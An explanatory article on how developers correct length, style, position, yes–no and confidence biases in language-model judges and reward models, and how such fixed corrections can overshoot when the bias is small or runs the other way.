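A correction based on human psychology could worsen a chatbot's bias if that bias runs in the opposite direction. Bhatt and Ivanova note in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* that people tend to answer "yes" to yes–no questions whatever the truth. Suppose a chatbot answers "no" to 60% of a set of questions when the correct answer is "no" for only 50%. A developer who assumes the chatbot shares the human bias, and makes "yes" 5 percentage points less likely, would raise the share of "no" answers to 65%.

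The same problem can affect a language model used to detect bias. If it tends to answer "no" when asked whether a pick is biased, it will miss biased picks of every kind. Horter and colleagues avoided this on their larger dataset by asking which of two answers was more biased, presenting the answers in both orders so that a preference for the first or second would cancel out.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that removing a bias requires a choice about how to fix it, and that some biases serve people well. The question about Linda has a right answer. But if a chatbot advises a user not to quit a job and then, when the user rewords the question, advises against staying, the contradiction does not show which advice to correct.

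## Fixed corrections in use for length, style and answer position

Developers routinely correct for the length of answers and the order in which a judge sees them, while corrections for raters' psychological biases are still mostly experimental. Because human ratings are slow and expensive, the judge is often a language model that is given a question and two answers and picks the better one. Its choices are used to rank chatbots on public leaderboards and can also serve as training data.

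### Why longer answers win

A longer answer usually contains more information, which is a good reason to prefer it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research that attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to this added information. It also cites evidence that reward models learn to score longer answers higher even if the extra text adds nothing, and that some judges pick a long answer even when it is wrong.

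Automated judges favour length more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve judges with human raters on the same pairs of answers. The judges picked the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, and people picked it 60.2% of the time. If the human figure is the standard, the judges are 4.7 points too high, and a correction that made them pick the longer answer half the time would leave them 10.2 points too low, more than doubling the error. People may overrate length too, so the right figure may be lower than 60.2%, but this correction would reduce the error only if it were below about 57%.

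### How developers remove length

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each word. *CoLD* (2025) includes such a penalty in a reward model for mathematical reasoning, along with a learned estimate of subtler signs of wordiness. If the penalty were 0.002 per word, for example, a 500-word answer would lose 1 point and a 100-word answer would lose 0.2, so the longer answer would have to score 0.8 higher before the penalty to tie.

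A second method is to estimate the effect of length and remove it from the results. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a leaderboard on which a GPT-4 judge compares each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline chatbot. They asked how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Their regression is

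P(chatbot wins) = logistic(q + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + g)

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The chatbot's general lead in quality is q, and g adjusts for how hard each instruction is. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word counts for less. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero.

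Suppose q = −0.2, φ = 0.8 and g = 0, and the chatbot's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the sum is 0.41 and the chatbot wins 60% of the time. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the chatbot wins 45% of the time.

In the real data, the win rate of one version of GPT-4 ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on whether it was asked for concise or detailed answers. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the leaderboard's ranking and one based on human users' votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant.

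The regression estimates the length coefficient φ from the judge's verdicts, so this correction does not assume that the judge prefers long answers. If a judge preferred short answers, φ would be negative, and removing the length term would help long answers. But each chatbot gets a single φ for all 805 instructions. If length helps on essays and hurts on requests for a phone number, the correction removes the average of the two effects from both kinds of instruction.

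The regression also cannot fully separate length from the quality that comes with it. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting all but a chatbot's best answers down to a few characters. An early version of the regression treated the resulting losses as an effect of length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

A third method, Odin, has the reward model produce two scores. Training pushes one to follow length and the other to be independent of it, and the first is then discarded. Developers can also balance the training comparisons so that the preferred answer is shorter as often as it is longer.

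### Corrections that go too far

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested Odin and balanced data on human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They also built a conditional correction, in which part of the reward model uses the question to set how much the length score counts. The table shows how often each reward model disagreed with the raters.

| Correction | All pairs | People chose the shorter answer | People chose the longer answer |
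|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 40.9% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Odin | 42.1% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Conditional | 36.8% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers divided the pairs, since any model that relies less on length will make more errors on pairs where the longer answer won. The overall figures are therefore more informative. Both uniform corrections increased disagreement in this test and in four others that used different data or language models. The conditional correction outperformed both in all five tests, but it outperformed using no correction in only two.

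Raters may overrate length themselves, so scores that disagree with them more are not necessarily worse. Bu and colleagues therefore trained chatbots with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the chatbot trained without a correction. With balanced data, answers were less than half as long, won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. Odin's answers won 30% and lost 22% on questions where people had chosen the shorter answer, but won 26% and lost 40% where people had chosen the longer one. With the conditional correction, answers won 37% overall and lost 28%.

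The sign of the bias can also change between generations of reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model write three answers to each school mathematics question: a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordier version of the correct one. The wordy versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

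| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model rewarded wordiness, while the four newer ones penalised it so much that they often gave a wrong answer the higher score. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length. This is plausible, but the newer models differ from the older one in other ways, and nobody trained the same model with and without the selection. The reversal also depends on the task. On a broader set of questions, Skywork-Llama-8B still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.27.

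A developer who adds a length penalty because older reward models favoured length would make the newer ones worse on these mathematics questions. This overcorrection is easy to miss. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, reports that a stronger correction ranks shorter answers higher and treats this as a reduction in bias. A strong enough correction creates a bias towards short answers, and the ranking alone does not show when that happens.

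Fein and colleagues corrected both kinds of model without deciding in advance whether to raise or lower the scores of wordy answers. They averaged a model's internal activity over wordy answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting pattern from the model's activity on every answer before scoring it. The older model's preference for correct wordy answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its rate for concise ones, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. Average accuracy on a general test fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

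### Padding and needed detail

A length correction with the right sign can still do harm if it removes a legitimate preference for detail along with the bias. Suppose a judge gives padded answers 0.5 too much credit but correctly scores a long, complete answer 0.4 above a short one that stops halfway. Deducting 0.5 from every long answer fixes the first error but puts the unfinished answer 0.1 ahead of the complete one.

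*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the preferences for longer answers and for formatted answers separately. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. In another 50, the answers had the same content, but one used markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and bullet points. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

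| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

A length penalty would probably help with the Llama and Gemini judges and hurt with Claude Sonnet 4. But the evidence for a reversal is weak, because Claude's figure of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. In another 25 pairs, one answer had been cut off, and each of the five judges picked the complete one at least 88% of the time, so Claude's slight preference for shorter answers did not come from a dislike of detail.

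Length bias may also have shrunk since developers designed their corrections. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on a standard set of conversations, but warns against generalising from one set of instructions and one measure. If the bias is that small for a given task, almost any penalty will be too large.

A reward that is unrelated to length may not be the right target either. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so a good reward might still rise with length.

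Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct can protect needed detail. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared this with rewarding brevity in every answer when training a small model to reason. The conditional reward led to higher accuracy and shorter answers. When short wrong answers were also rewarded, they could score about as well as long correct ones, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers. This remedy requires questions whose answers a program can check.

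No published study compares a widely used chatbot trained with a length correction in its reward to one trained without it, so there is no direct evidence of harm in that setting. The nearest case involves an instruction rather than a reward. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant to keep text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. A length limit can therefore do harm that narrow tests miss, even if it allows exceptions for detail.

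Style raises the same problem. On 30 of the markdown pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. A deduction large enough for the Gemini judges would make GPT-4o favour plain text. Developers could avoid estimating the bias by putting both answers in the same format before judging, but that would also remove useful formatting, such as a table that makes five phone contracts easier to compare. These studies did not test whether style corrections do such harm in practice.

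### Why swapping the order works

Answer order also affects automated judges, but they differ in which position they favor. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* saw each pair in both orders. They chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second answer. Among 908 pairs of summaries where order affected its verdicts, it chose the second answer in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for one.

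Position bias can reverse direction even for a single judge. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the second answer by 273 pairs to 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A developer who had seen only the *BayesJudge* result would have given the first answer a bonus, increasing the bias on those 29 questions.

Developers can avoid estimating the direction by showing the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed. Let d be the lead of answer A in log odds, and let p be the advantage of coming first, which is negative if the judge favours the second answer. Then

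log odds for A when A comes first = d + p

log odds for A when A comes second = d − p

The average of the two log odds is d, whatever the size or sign of p. With d = 0.4 and p = 0.6, the judge picks A 73% of the time when it comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. The log odds average 0.4, which corresponds to picking A 60% of the time. With p = −0.6, the 73% and 45% swap and the average stays the same.

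Most judges give only a verdict, so developers usually have them judge each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and otherwise record a tie. This doubles the cost. In Soumik's tests, judging in both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human raters by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was not significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. A cheaper option is to show each pair once in a random order, which removes position bias from the average over many pairs but not from any single verdict.

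Swapping the answer order cannot recover information the judge never provided. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders, the swap correctly produced a tie but did not show which summary was better. Such ties can be common. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for a small Llama model.

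The method requires a second version of the question that has the same right answer and an equally strong bias in the opposite direction. Swapping the order of the answers meets the first condition exactly, and meets the second if p is the same in both orders. A yes–no question may also meet both conditions if a developer can reword it so that "no" means what "yes" meant before. Describing the same gamble as a gain and then as a loss is less suitable, because the two errors may not be equal and opposite.

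The lengths of two answers cannot be swapped exactly, because shortening the long one and expanding the short one may change what they say. The closest substitute is to rewrite pairs so that content and wordiness vary separately, as Kim, Oh and Lee do in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. No equivalent swap exists for overconfidence on hard questions, because making the question easy would change the right level of confidence.

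### Judges that are too sure or not sure enough

Some developers also use a judge's stated confidence to decide which verdicts a person should check. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that stated confidence considerably overstates how often judges are right. A natural fixed correction would be to lower it in every case, but language models are sometimes underconfident.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models and found the same hard–easy effect that psychologists report in people. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. They were also overconfident when judging whether given answers were correct, in a task where about half of the answers were false.

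The researchers varied difficulty without changing the kind of question by asking models to guess a person's age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true probability of success from official life tables, so the effect could not come from a lucky draw of questions. On the hardest version, models were 34.2% confident when the true probability was 9.6%, but they tended toward underconfidence as the task became easier. For every 10-point rise in difficulty, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in ordinary chat models and by less than 2 in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A correction fitted to one type would therefore not suit the other.

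A bias can also change direction while the question stays the same. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed the model advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and compared its confidence in its first answer with the confidence that correct updating would give. The table shows the average error for their main model, Gemma 3 12B.

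| Advice | Own answer hidden | Own answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When the model's own answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. For example, if the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.6 times as large would take it to about 36%.

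Hiding a model's own answer from it almost eliminates overconfidence when the model receives no advice. When the model receives opposing advice, hiding the answer turns a small overconfidence into a large underconfidence, because the confidence it gained from seeing its answer had been offsetting its overreaction to the advice. These models were answering questions, not judging other models' answers, so the evidence of underconfidence in judges is weaker than the evidence of overconfidence.

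Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured how often a confidence correction does harm when developers move it to a new task. They had judges state the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks such as mathematics, summarising and coding. They then fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another:

corrected log odds = a × stated log odds + b

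The parameter a stretches or compresses the judge's confidence, and b shifts it up or down. The transferred correction did harm in 34% of cases. A correction without the shift, fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task, did harm in 9%. Most of the judges were small models, so the rates may differ for larger ones.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot skip the labelling just by transferring a correction only between tasks with a similar share of correct answers. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 75% chance of being correct and the other half a 25% chance. On one task, those percentages are accurate. On another, only 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct. Half of the answers are correct on each task, but the judge's confidence is accurate on the first task and wrong by 50 points on the second.
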